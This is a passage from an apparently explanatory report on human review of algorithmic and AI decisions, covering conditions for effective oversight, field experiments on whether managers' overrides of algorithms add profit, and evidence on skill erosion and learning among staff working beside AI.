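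Suppose agents at the supermarket take 600 actions a day, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Checking everything would take the manager five hours. If software can verify 400 of the actions and she can easily reverse another 170, she has 30 left to check, which takes 15 minutes. This works only if somebody has sorted the actions correctly. If an agent can edit a supplier's bank details as easily as a shopping list, it needs limits on what it may do without asking.

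### Conditions for effective oversight

Supporters of human review can accept most of this evidence but reply that it describes badly organised review. Gaube, Langer and colleagues set out five conditions for effective oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), by which they mean oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. The examples below apply these conditions to the bread order.

| Condition | How the manager could fail to meet it |
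|---|---|
| The relevant information is available | The screen shows 140 loaves but not last week's sales or the forecast's inputs |
| The reviewer notices it | The warning is on line 31 of 40 |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | She cuts the order for rain that the forecast has already allowed for |
| The reviewer has the authority, skill and willingness to act | Head office questions her about every change |
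| An intervention is feasible | The bakery has already loaded the van |

All five conditions must hold at once. A manager who has full authority but the wrong information is no better able to correct a decision than one who has the right information but can't change the result. By ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors did not meet the first condition, so meeting the others would have made little difference.

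Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. The manager corrects today's order, an analyst at head office watches for forecasts that drift over several weeks, and a compliance officer checks that the chain meets its legal duties. The manager doesn't have to fix the forecast herself, but she needs a way to report problems to someone who can. The researchers tried out their template for planning oversight on four uses of AI, including hiring, where they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave problems to the other. They tested the template only on paper and did not measure whether oversight prevented any harm.

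Reviewers' willingness to object is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on an organisation chart. A reviewer whose bonus depends on speed, or whose boss resents delays, has the power to object but good reasons not to. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from approval. The Platform Work Directive's protection against dismissal serves the same purpose. A firm outside the directive's scope could promise its reviewers the same protection, though they might not believe it until someone had objected and kept their job.

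Firms can also test whether review works. Since the number of overrides is a poor guide, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors. Suppose the chain adds 20 absurd orders to the manager's queue over a few months and blocks them from reaching the bakery. Her approval is much better evidence that an order is sound if she catches 18 of them than if she catches four, even if her override rate is the same in both cases. They warn that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge staff. Reviewers may also learn to spot the planted errors and miss the real ones.

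Reviewers who rarely override an algorithm can still have a lot of influence. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) studies a reviewer who may depart from an algorithm's recommendation in only a small share of cases. In its experiment on a standard dataset, even this limited power had a large effect on the results. Suppose an employment service has 100 training places for 1,000 job seekers, and its algorithm gives 50 of the places to women, as the service intends. A reviewer who changes just 2% of the decisions can move ten places from women to men. The share of women falls from 50% to 40%, although the reviewer agreed with the algorithm 98% of the time. So reviewers need to know what the organisation is trying to achieve, and a firm that wants review to affect decisions must also accept that reviewers may work against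 its aims.

### Placing the burden on the organisation

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it, testing first members of the public and then the staff who will use it. The agency would publish the report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. The agency would then keep monitoring how staff use the system. Green would still allow human review, but would presume it ineffective until the agency showed otherwise.

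Firms could run the same experiments. Agarwal and colleagues ran a test of this kind for fact-checking when they measured V(x), the share of cases people get right when they see the AI's estimate. But a firm has no electorate to approve its report, so an auditor, a regulator or the threat of a lawsuit would have to take the voters' place, and each has weaknesses.

Tests before use work best when the system has a narrow task and conditions stay the same. The car lenders described earlier would have passed any test in 2019 and still suffered more defaults during the pandemic. Agents are harder to test because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do, and thorough tests of multi-step tasks cost more than most firms can afford. They conclude that humans need to supervise the agent while it runs, which brings back the problem of the overloaded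 reviewer.

Auditors can check whether a reviewer exists, has had training and has a button to press, but Gaube and colleagues note that it is much harder to turn "effective oversight" into testable criteria. An auditor who counted signatures at Cigna would have found a doctor's name on every rejection, but would have learned more by checking the time spent on each claim or planting some valid claims among the mismatches.

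Liability gives the firm a reason to care about results, whatever its written procedures. From 9 December 2026, revised EU rules on defective products will cover software, including AI. They let people claim for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss, so they won't help someone who is wrongly refused a bank loan. Lawsuits are also slow. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, Cigna and the patients said in August that they were still questioning witnesses, after Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial is due to start on 30 November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued. People can sue only over what they find out about. The man with the vitamin D deficiency was a doctor and appealed twice, but he had never heard of PxDx.

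## Do managers add information when they override an algorithm?

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed whatever the algorithm sent them. In many other firms, staff routinely change the algorithm's output, and the firm needs to know whether their changes add information the algorithm lacked. The best evidence comes from firms that followed some overrides, ignored others and compared the profits. Comparing staff who override often with staff who rarely do won't settle the question, because the frequent overriders may have harder markets, as at Zara.

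### Two experiments with car parts

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes a study published in 2020 in which Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested the decisions of buyers at an American car-parts retailer. The buyers had to predict which parts customers would need, because a car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and drivers whose cars have broken down won't wait for a back order. The retailer had built a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and each product's history to flag underperforming products for removal from particular stores. The buyers rejected more than half of its choices and kept those products on the shelf.

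For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides for more than 30,000 products in some stores and ignored them in others, choosing the stores at random. It could then compare the results of following and ignoring the same override. Following the overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products that were new to the market. Most car parts are not new, so the losses on older products outweighed these gains.

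The buyers seem to have done better with new parts because they talked to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealers order its replacement parts directly from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturer therefore knows which parts are in demand before an independent retailer has any sales to analyse. The tool had no data on those orders, but buyers heard about them from suppliers' staff, sometimes over a drink. Once a part has sold for ten years, its sales history probably contains most of what a supplier could tell a buyer.

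Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele reported the opposite overall result in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025). The experiment, also at an American spare-parts chain, covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Merchants changed the demand forecast, and an inventory algorithm then worked out what to stock. The chain used the merchants' figures for some products and the algorithm's own forecast for others. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average.

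Nearly all the gain came from the products with the highest gross margin, which the researchers calculated as the previous year's unit sales multiplied by the profit per unit. The top tenth of products produced 66% of the gain and the next tenth 31%. This is partly because those products earned most of the margin to begin with, but in three of the five lowest tenths the merchants' changes reduced profit. Had merchants reviewed only the top 30% of products, the gain would have been about 7% larger than from reviewing all of them. That estimate is slightly high because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, but any firm can rank its products by last year's margin before assigning reviews.

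New products, only 3% of the range, again stood out because the merchants' changes added far more profit per product there than elsewhere. The changes also helped more with parts from large suppliers, which fits the idea that merchants learn from their suppliers.

### How much an adjustment has to know

A manager can be right that a forecast is too low and still make it less accurate by raising it too far. Suppose the ordering system forecasts sales of 140 loaves and the supermarket manager raises the forecast to 180. If the shop sells 150, the system's forecast was off by 10 and hers was off by 30. She improves the forecast only if sales exceed 160, so the system's forecast must have been too low by more than half of her adjustment.

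Kesavan and his co-authors give the same condition for many forecasts at once. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus actual sales) and η the person's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

Adjusting the algorithm's forecast reduces the variance of its error only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η), where ε is the algorithm's error and η is the merchants' adjustment. At the car-parts chain, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065. This means that when merchants raised a forecast by 10 units, the algorithm's figure had been about 8.7 units too low on average, well above the 5 units needed for the adjustment to help. Almost none of the improvement came from correcting a constant bias, which a simple formula could also do, so the merchants did know something about individual products.

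Accuracy was still a poor guide to profit. The merchants' changes barely affected the average accuracy of forecasts for established products, yet profit rose on the high-margin products in that group. The forecasts seem to have improved for those products and, if anything, got worse for the low-margin ones. If the chain had judged its merchants by average accuracy alone, it would have concluded that their changes to these forecasts had little value.

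### The stage at which people step in

The stage at which people stepped in might explain the results of the two experiments. In the first, buyers overruled a decision, while in the second, merchants corrected an input and left the decision to the algorithm. There is a good argument for correcting the input. The supermarket manager knows that the sports day will bring in more customers, but the best order also depends on what it costs to throw away a loaf and what it costs to miss a sale. If she enters 180 as a forecast, the system can do that calculation. If she enters an order instead, she has to do it in her head.

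Laboratory evidence suggests that managers can add information an algorithm lacks. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises eight experiments by Flicker (2025) on inventory decisions. In Flicker's method, managers give a forecast, and the algorithm corrects it for bias and calculates the order from it. This method did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithm alone.

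But the two car-parts experiments also covered different products. The tool in the first flagged only products that were doing badly, and in the second, merchants' changes lost money on several groups of low-earning products. If the second chain had tested only its slowest sellers, it might well have found that merchants reduced profit there too, whether they changed the forecast or the decision. A clean test, which neither experiment ran, would let the same staff correct the forecast for some products and overrule the decision for others, chosen at random.

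### A lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Loan officers decided on applications from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided on all of them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation and an officer has decided. The company brought officers back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which gave the AI less room to cover high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards a wider range of small businesses, for which its data presumably lacked more of the relevant information.

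The AI analyses over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer. The officer and the employee who took the application meet the borrower online for about half an hour, and then the officer makes the decision and writes down the reasons. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. For each loan, they compared the profit from the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit from the AI's terms. The officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan for the AI's terms. In 43% of cases, though, the officer's changes reduced the profit.

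The officers' notes help explain why results differed. Economists use *soft information* to mean knowledge that is hard to put in a database, such as whether a borrower's son would help with repayments. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was under different circumstances, in percentage points of the amount lent. Their contribution averaged 0.21 points. An asterisk marks figures that could easily be due to chance.

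| Circumstance | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 | +0.20* | +0.79 |
| The notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 | +0.02* | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31* |
| The application comes from a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20* |
| The officer is behind the usual pace of approvals | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
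| The borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| The officer requests documents the AI has already processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| The officer decides during the busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00* | −0.60 |
| The officer decides just before or after a holiday | −0.39 | −0.22* | −0.85 |

Officers added more when they had soft information and less when they had a reason to be lenient. They are supposed to visit and check the employees who collect applications, but probably visit remote areas less. Shared origins matter a lot in Chinese business, and officers seem to have favoured borrowers from their own province. The company also deliberately pressured officers to approve applications by putting up a large screen that showed each officer's progress in real time.

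Chen and colleagues argue that the AI handles complicated finances well, so an officer who departs from its advice at least as much on borrowers with other loans as on those without must distrust it. They also interpret requests for documents as evidence of this algorithm aversion. These are their weakest measures. An officer might trust the AI and still be worse at judging complicated borrowers, and asking to see a bank statement may be ordinary care. One officer did tell the researchers that, after more than ten years in the job, officers judged better than the model.

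### What the new incentive scheme changed

Until July 2024, the officers' formal evaluation did not explicitly include how well their loans performed. From 1 July, half of the evaluation depended on the number of loans they approved and half on the default rate of the loans they had approved in the previous 12 months.

The last two columns of the table show that what officers learned about families and business prospects became more valuable, which suggests that they gathered it more carefully or used it more sensibly. Ties to the borrower's province and weak supervision in remote areas did much less damage. But falling behind, fatigue and the supposed signs of algorithm aversion did more damage than before. Officers who will lose pay if a loan goes bad have a reason to investigate it more thoroughly, but the number of approvals still made up half of their evaluation, so they still had to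 work quickly. They may also have become less willing to leave a decision to the AI when they would bear the consequences.

The company introduced the scheme for all officers at once, so there is no comparison group. At about the same time, it separated the loan department from the department that finds customers, whose main target was the number of loans, and this may explain some of the improvement.

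### What the lender's figures leave out

Chen and colleagues could not observe what the AI's terms would have earned, so they estimated it by assuming that borrowers would have drawn credit in proportion to the AI's limit and would have defaulted exactly when they actually did. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a conference discussion of the study, Liu (2026) finds the second assumption the most troubling. If the AI recommends a limit of 100,000 yuan, the officer grants 200,000, and the borrower can't keep up with the payments, the larger loan may have caused the default. But the calculation counts the AI's smaller loan as defaulting too, which hides much of the officer's mistake. Chen and colleagues found similar results when they left out all defaulted loans, but that also leaves out these mistakes.

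The officers earned more profit than the AI mainly because they lent more. Their credit limits were 27% higher on average, but their profit was only 9% higher. If the company could have lent the difference to other customers at a similar return, the officers would have had no advantage.

The data also contain only loans that an officer approved, because Chinese privacy rules prevent the company from keeping information about rejected applicants. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of these loans, so there is plenty of evidence about officers who overrode a recommendation to reject, but none about officers who overrode a recommendation to approve. The company told the researchers that officers rarely do the latter. Liu suggests that the company publish the rate, since under 5% would be little cause for concern. Liu also points out that if officers approve doubtful applicants mainly when they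 have heard something good about them, that information will look more valuable in the data than it is.

For these reasons, the average gain of 9% is weak evidence that officers beat the AI. The differences between circumstances are somewhat more reliable, because comparing groups of loans cancels out any error that affects every loan equally. Liu objects that this error may well affect some loans more than others.

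### Borrowers the model knows little about

With random assignment, researchers don't have to guess what an algorithm would have earned. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All of the suppliers received credit scores and recommended credit limits from Credit2B. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half also got a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

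Over the next three months, the suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommended limits than the others did, and the credit risk of their customers improved by comparison. The improvement came entirely from private firms that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. Knowing a customer personally apparently helped only when the customer left little data that a model could use. This fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument that local knowledge loses its advantage as more of it becomes data.

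When several suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on more risk but won more orders afterwards. Whether this was a mistake depends on how much their firms valued sales relative to credit risk. The model predicted only late payment, so its predictions did not account for the sales that a slightly riskier customer would bring. In the published version of the study, *Machine plus man* (2020), the suppliers with the slider had both lower credit risk and higher future orders across all their customers.

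*Technology is changing lending*, a discussion of the experiment, notes that suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendation. The experiment therefore measures the effect of making overrides easy and inviting people to use them, not the full value of having the right to override. *Machine + Man* covers only a few months, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* compares a model's prices with those set by salespeople who sell to other firms. The model's prices were more profitable in most cases, but the salespeople did better with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

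### Pressure from store owners

Overrides can also bring someone else's interests into the decision. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports a study by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole at a car-parts retailer. None of the studies names its retailer, so this may be the same one as before. The company supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store can hold only about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers can overrule it.

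In the product category the researchers examined, managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations. About four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. In another 10% of decisions, managers accepted a recommendation they could have improved.

Managers had useful knowledge about some products, but they overrode the model almost as often on the rest. They did better with new parts and with parts whose demand was volatile, and the researchers conclude that managers can sense where the model is weak. However, the odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If managers override 48% of recommendations for the older part, they override about 50% for the new one.

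The company serves both its own stores and independent ones. Independent owners worry more about cash, and managers say these owners suspect the model is a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model equally often for both kinds of store, but they declined to stock a part it had recommended in 37% of overrides for independent stores, compared with 7% for company stores. These rejections made the stocking decisions worse, because the parts would often have sold.

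A firm that tracked only how often its managers overrode the model would have seen no difference between the two kinds of store, so it should also record the direction of overrides. It could also change the owners' incentives. The researchers suggest selling on consignment, where the store pays for a part only after a customer has bought it, so that a cautious owner has less reason to refuse stock. But an owner who is short of cash may be right to want fewer parts, even if each of them would eventually have sold.

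### Predicting which overrides will pay

If some overrides help and others do harm, a firm might try to tell them apart before they take effect. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has tested this. Its algorithm sets a price for each product in each country, and that price stands unless a category manager, such as the one for men's outdoor sportswear, overrides it with a larger discount. The managers follow fashion closely, but they set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can vary it by country.

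Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, used a simple forecast to rank managers' proposed discounts. For each product, they compared the profit margin that the company's software predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at the algorithm's price. Their first experiment used the worse half of the proposals, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the researchers blocked a random share of these proposals without telling the managers. Where they blocked a proposal, prices were 30% higher, revenue was 60% lower and profit was 237% higher. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because some of these products were losing money at the managers' prices.

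The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group. Among the products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38%, but profit did not clearly change. Blocking the overrides that the forecast ranked in the better half reduced profit, while blocking those in the worse half seemed to increase it. The first experiment also found an increase from blocking the worse half, but this time it could have been due to chance. Zalando would therefore do better to filter the managers' overrides than to accept or block them all.

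It is less clear that the good overrides contained information. Zalando limits how far the algorithm can change a price in one week, in case its forecast is wrong, but managers can go beyond these limits. Huelden and colleagues think this freedom explains many of the profitable overrides. If so, the company's software had already forecast that the manager's price would do well, and the manager mainly added the confidence to act on that forecast.

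A filter like this would also block the supermarket manager's order for the sports day, unless she could bypass it by giving a specific reason. Two weeks is a short time in fashion, since a shop that refuses to discount its summer clothes in July may still have them in September. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, which helps explain how they could run experiments on this scale.

### Fitting the arrangement to the person

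The same authority to make decisions may help one employee and hinder another. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes a field experiment by Krakowski and colleagues (2025) with the sales force of a multinational pharmaceutical company. The researchers varied the work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives of salespeople working with an AI system, and tried to match these to each person's cognitive style, or preferred way of thinking and solving problems.

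Salespeople performed better when the arrangement suited them, but could do worse than they had without it when it did not. Interviews and similar evidence suggest that a poor fit left people with conflicting or unclear roles, and that some hardly used the system.

The result complicates any attempt to set one rule about who decides. It also reflects four changes made together, so it doesn't show how much the decision right mattered by itself. A firm that gave some staff more authority than others based on a personality test would have to explain this to them, and they might object. Offering people a choice of ways to work with the system would be easier to defend, although they might not choose the one that suits them best.

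### When an override is worth having

Overrides are most likely to help when the person has a source of information that the algorithm lacks. The buyers had suppliers who knew how new parts were selling, and the loan officers had half an hour with the borrower. Experience alone seems to help much less, because an algorithm trained on the firm's records has already learned from most of the same cases. AICPA & CIMA, the accountancy association that published a summary of the car-parts stocking study, likewise emphasises staff's ability to obtain varied information that the model cannot capture. A firm could act on this by asking for the source of each override and looking for specific facts, such as "the school has a sports day", rather than impressions, such as "140 looks low".

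Uncertainty is a less reliable guide to when managers help. In the stocking study, managers helped more when demand was volatile, but Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found nearly the opposite. In their field experiment with about 1,888 retail products, people improved the algorithm's forecasts most when the forecasts were long-range and uncertainty was low, and least when they were short-range and uncertainty was high. The two results may involve different kinds of uncertainty. A supplier may know that sales of a part are volatile because a new car model is catching on, but when sales vary by chance, a manager who reacts to each change only adds noise.

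Even good information helps only if the person's interests are close to the firm's and the amount at stake justifies the time. The car-parts merchants earned almost all of their gain on a fifth of the products, and the hotel managers described earlier left most prices alone. People also have to weight their information correctly in each case. Those who always average their own figure with the algorithm's will adjust it too little on the day of the sports event and too much on an ordinary day.

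A firm can't tell from these studies how good its own managers' overrides are, but it can copy the first car-parts experiment. The supermarket chain could ask managers to choose a reason for each change to an order, ignore a random tenth of the changes, and compare waste and empty shelves with and without the changes. One shop would need years to learn anything about school sports days, but a hundred shops might collect enough examples in a summer. Occasionally, a shop would run out of bread on a sports day because its manager's change was ignored. That risk is acceptable for bread, but a bank that ignored a tenth of its loan officers' warnings would risk greater losses.

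## Do people stay attentive and skilled beside a good algorithm?

A supermarket manager whose changes to the bread order add information this year may add none in five years. Because the ordering system is usually right, she may stop thinking about its forecast before she confirms it. She could reverse this loss of effort at once. But after years of confirming forecasts, she may also lose the skill to make one herself, and recovering it could take months. A firm that confuses the two problems may send inattentive staff on training courses, or offer bonuses for care to people who no longer know how to do the work.

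### Recruiters with better and worse advice

The model by Athey and her co-authors predicts that people make less effort as an AI improves. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who chose applicants to interview for a software job that required strong maths. The applications came from an international survey that had tested each person's maths, so each recruiter's answers could be marked right or wrong. Each recruiter judged 44 applications: four alone, eight with an AI's recommendations and feedback on each answer, and 32 that counted. Recruiters earned about $40 an hour, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly gave them one of three AIs or none, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

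| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application | How often recruiters followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds | – |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds | 53% |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent about 50% more time on each application than any other group, and did at least as well as those whose AI was 85% accurate. The one-point difference in accuracy between these two groups of recruiters could easily be chance. A second measure, scored from 1 to 10, rewards people for being confident when they are right. On that measure, recruiters with the weaker AI scored 7.37 and those with the better AI scored 7.16, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

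The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters work harder than usual, perhaps because deciding whether to disagree takes time, so "falling asleep" is a slightly misleading description of this result. In Dell'Acqua's model, people without useful advice should work hardest, but recruiters with no AI spent no longer on an application than those with the 85% AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI used their extra time to think, since they did not open significantly more of each application.

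Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker AI to experienced recruiters. Those who reported considerable experience in the field were right 76.3% of the time with the 75% AI and 74.2% with the 85% AI. The others were right 70.3% of the time with the 75% AI and 72.4% with the 85% AI. Both groups spent longer with the weaker AI, but only the experienced recruiters seem to have made better decisions as a result. They were also more inclined to trust their own judgement, which did not help when the AI was perfect, and they scored 84.1% in that case, compared with 86.7% for the less experienced. These groups are small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

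These results are not a reason for firms to buy worse AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if the recruiters had left it alone. The recruiters who used it lowered its accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and those with the 75% AI added almost nothing to its accuracy. The 85% AI would probably have won on the second measure too, since it would have scored 8.65, well above either group of recruiters, if each of its recommendations had counted as fully confident. The recruiters saw only a short CV, so they had little private information to contribute.

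Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the two AIs with different words as well as different numbers. One had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to the wording. Collins is more confident in the finding about time, which is much stronger statistically.

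A firm that must keep a person in the loop, for example because the law requires it, still has to worry about how much effort that person makes. But less effort doesn't always lead to worse decisions, as the fact-checking experiment showed.

### How an accounting firm forgot part of its job

Skills can take years to fade, so researchers rarely get to study the loss. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe a case they found by chance while interviewing staff at an accounting firm in northern Europe about automation. Several accountants said they were struggling to do by hand what software had done for them for seven years.

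The task was fixed asset accounting, which means tracking the value of a client's buildings, machines and vehicles as they age. Tax rules and accounting rules calculate the loss of value differently, and an accountant has to follow the difference from year to year. In 2008 the firm introduced software that did all of this and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. Users could look up how it had calculated each figure. The firm also appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others about changes in the law.

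The software worked so well that queries from the tax office almost stopped. The accountants began to trust it completely and rarely looked at its calculations. One recalled not paying attention during internal training because the software already took care of the rules. They also sent its reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for their contents. When the office asked a question, another accountant pasted in the answer that the software suggested. The accountants therefore had formal but no longer real authority over the reports.

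Their managers saw faster work and no errors, so they did not test the accountants' knowledge or require outside training. In 2015 they replaced the software to run everything on one accounting system, without realising how much the old software had been doing. The new system had no functions for fixed assets. The one accountant who had kept up with the rules left soon afterwards.

Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the firm's balance sheets did not match. The accountants had not entered the differences between the tax and accounting figures, because they had not known that the old software entered them. The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier to find the errors and correct the reports.

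Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with four causal loops. A balancing loop reduces a problem, whereas a reinforcing loop makes it worse with each cycle.

| Loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness (balancing) | Difficult work makes accountants pay attention, which builds skill, which makes the work easier |
| Reliance (balancing) | Difficult work makes accountants turn to software, which makes the work easier at once |
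| Individual skill erosion (reinforcing) | Relying on software makes accountants complacent; they pay less attention and lose skill, so they would find the work harder by hand and rely on software even more |
| Organisational skill erosion (reinforcing) | Relying on software improves the firm's results; managers become complacent and stop enforcing training, so accountants pay less attention and lose skill |

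Learning and software both make the work easier, but software does so immediately, so the accountants had little reason to learn once they had it. Nothing in the loops alerts anyone to the loss of skill, because the firm's results keep improving until the software fails or somebody removes it.

The firm recovered as its accountants worked out the old software's methods from its records and spreadsheets, studied the law, and wrote manuals for one another. Managers organised workshops on practice cases and made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and the firm was trying to automate some repetitive steps again. This time it expected each team to understand the work, with the team leader helping only when nobody else could.

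The evidence comes from interviews, most of them held after the event. Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves, and nobody measured their skills before or after. Two of the four had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points, so part of the firm's problem was that new staff never acquired the skill. A firm that only checks whether its experienced staff are forgetting things would miss this. The software was reliable for seven years, and the trouble came from removing it without checking what the staff could still do.

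### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Doctors' skills are easier to measure. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it once they were used to having it.

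In the three months before the clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number the doctors found per patient did not change.

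The study was observational and had no comparison clinic without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. If they were busier after the change and withdrew it faster, they would have found fewer.

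Even if the AI did cause the fall, it may have reduced effort more than skill. Doctors with that much experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like, but they may have searched less thoroughly because they had got used to the system's help. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes moved less across the image when such a system was on.

One way to tell the difference is to take the AI away and see whether performance stays low. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues did this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), with 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

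| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, a side effect of working with the AI on other days. That would make it a loss of effort. But the Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

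*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, concludes that the evidence does not show how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. For now, the Polish study gives clinics good reason to keep measuring what their doctors find without AI, but they can't use it to predict reliably how much skill those doctors will lose.

### People who learned from the algorithm

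People can also learn from an algorithm. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received an AI system that suggested replies during customer chats. The system had learned from past chats which replies tended to solve problems, so it passed the best agents' habits on to everyone else. Agents with the system solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. The best agents became a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

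The system sometimes broke down and suggested nothing, which gave the researchers an unplanned test of the agents' skill. During these outages, agents who had used the system still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was larger among those who had used it for longer and had followed its suggestions more closely. If they had merely copied the suggestions, the gain should have disappeared during the outages.

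The support agents probably learned more than the accountants because they read each suggestion, decided whether to send it, and saw the customer's reaction within minutes. The accountants just pressed a button and received a finished form. Many of the agents were also new, so they had more to learn and fewer existing skills to lose.

Beginners in medicine may benefit in the same way, but the evidence is thinner. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the increase almost entirely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three who had found the fewest growths at the start did few colonoscopies in the last period, which raised the group's average. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found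 that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors.

### More accurate but more alike

People can learn from an algorithm and still become less useful to the firm. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which people classified images with or without an AI's advice. The advice made each person more accurate but reduced what the researchers call unique human knowledge, meaning what people know that the AI does not.

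Suppose an AI classifies 80 of 100 images correctly. A person working alone gets 70 right, including 14 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. With the AI's advice, she gets 78 right, but only 4 of those 20. A firm that tracked her overall accuracy would see an improvement, but she has become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is a problem if the firm employs her to do that.

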